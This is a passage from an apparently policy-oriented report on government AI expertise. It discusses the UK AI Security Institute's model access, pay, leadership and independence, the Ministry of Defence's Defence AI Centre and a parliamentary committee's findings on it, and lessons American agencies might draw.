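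Another attraction is access to several companies' models before release. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for testing. According to *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, another AI Security Institute job advertisement, the institute also has "unique access" to the written reasoning of models from multiple developers. Its staff can therefore compare reasoning across companies' models, which an employee of one company usually can't do.

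But The Star notes that the companies don't tell the institute how they train their models. The institute also has no power to demand access. An AI company could stop cooperating, or Washington could cut off foreigners' access, as it did in June 2026.

Dependence on goodwill could make the testers cautious. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reported criticism that such institutes' close relations with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. AISI has published unflattering results about leading models, which is somewhat reassuring, but it keeps a lot of its research private, so outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished results are harsher.

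It has been stricter than the American Tech Force about one kind of financial conflict of interest. Its first head, the investor Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining. Investors valued the company at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and might soon value it at $900 billion, so he gave up a possible 225-fold gain, ignoring any dilution of his stake. Few engineers with a mortgage would do the same, so requiring this of everyone would probably shrink the pool of recruits.

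How long people stay is less clear. An old advertisement from the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, offered loans and secondments of 12 to 24 months, and some staff describe their time there as a "tour of duty." The leadership has also changed. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was interim director in May 2026. By late November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

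The institute has been steadier than its American counterpart. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, created it in 2023, and two Labour prime ministers have kept it. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The same package included a separate biosecurity laboratory that will receive up to £200 million in credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Ministers who accept such help may find it harder to publicize faults in the companies' models.

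Beaumont's move brought GCHQ experience to AISI, which also shares findings with the national security agencies. Some other security technologists in Britain are paid less. In autumn 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, a research body that works with those agencies, advertised a permanent job in Cheltenham, where GCHQ is based, for £57,000 to £62,000. That is below AISI's lowest pay band, though the two jobs may require different levels of experience.

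### Britain's Ministry of Defence

The Ministry of Defence has its own AI centre, separate from the AI Security Institute, which does not choose software for the army. The government announced the Defence AI Centre in 2020 as the focal point for AI research and technical questions across the armed forces. The centre also writes handbooks, arranges exchanges with universities and companies, and helps small firms learn how to sell to the military.

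The UK's Defence AI Centre had little authority. A one-star officer ran it, and each service had its own AI centre. Witnesses questioned by members of Parliament did not know where the centre was or were unsure whether it had premises, according to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025).

The committee found that the ministry had not made clear which AI skills it needed. In 2022 the ministry had promised a framework describing them, and it was still working on it in December 2024. Witnesses described capable "pocket experts" in isolated parts of the organization. The research group RAND Europe said that technical knowledge was concentrated in the Defence AI Centre and the ministry's science laboratory, while the people who decided what to buy worked in the armed services. About forty senior leaders had taken a digital course, which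 included only one session on AI.

Witnesses agreed that pay was well below market rates. A senior official replied that a new framework offered the median private-sector rate and could add up to £18,000 a year to some salaries. By comparison, the smallest technical allowance at AISI is £25,150. The ministry also has fewer candidates to recruit from, because many people who study or work on AI in Britain are foreign citizens and can't easily join sensitive projects.

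Several of the committee's witnesses worked for companies such as Palantir and Anduril, which would gain if the ministry bought more AI, and this is a reason to discount their complaints about slow purchasing. The findings on staff are less affected, since academics and the ministry's own officials supplied much of that evidence. Most of the testimony dates from early 2024, so it describes the ministry before the newest AI models were released.

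The committee wanted the ministry to map its skills, give the Defence AI Centre its own building, and let specialists move between the military and industry. One witness suggested hiring specialists from companies for four to six years, two or three times as long as an American War Force tour. Another warned that the ministry had tried such "zig-zag" careers before and found them difficult. The committee also wanted the head of the armed forces to take charge of the change, and Strategic Command to keep the services' AI systems compatible with one another.

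Soon after the report came out, Defence Minister Maria Eagle told Parliament that the ministry had to draw on outside expertise, and named the Defence AI Centre and a purchasing team called CommercialX as ways to do so, according to UK Defence Journal's *Balancing public and private sector roles in defence AI*. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025) followed on April 4. In July the government created UK Defence Innovation to fund and support companies with new technology, and gave it a year to become fully operational, according to a ministerial statement to Parliament. The government also renamed Strategic Command the Cyber & Specialist Operations Command.

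The committee's simpler proposals, such as placements in industry and a list of the skills the ministry lacks, look more useful for giving naval officers the knowledge to choose between suppliers, and would cost much less than a new innovation body. That body may help companies that want to sell to the armed forces, but it doesn't give officers this knowledge.

### What American agencies could copy

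Conscription is the hardest part of Israel's system to copy. Without it, the Pentagon couldn't test most of a generation at 18 or count on thousands of engineers having served in the same unit. The Pentagon could still adopt part of Talpiot by paying for a demanding degree in return for six years of technical work, with visits to operational units along the way. The United States already gives cybersecurity students scholarships in return for government service. A longer commitment would put off some applicants, but those who accepted would stay long enough to learn an agency's work.

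Israel's reserve works partly because the country is small enough for an engineer in Tel Aviv to reach most bases within a few hours, and because reservists return to colleagues they know. American agencies could get some of the same benefit by recalling their former staff every year.

China's system offers less to copy than its reputation suggests. American military laboratories could offer more long technical careers like those in China's military universities, which don't require one-party rule. But the power to press companies into service depends on state control, and even with that power the PLA still buys from private suppliers and complains about its own officers.

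Britain's institute, AISI, is the easiest to copy because the United States already has a similar one in CAISI. The United States could legally match AISI's pay. Hiring foreign researchers for unclassified tests would be harder because it would require wider exceptions to the citizenship rule, and those researchers could not work on the NSA's classified benchmark. The larger difference is in money and political support. AISI's extra £120 million, about $160 million, would cover almost two years of the full American evaluation team that the Institute for Progress proposed.
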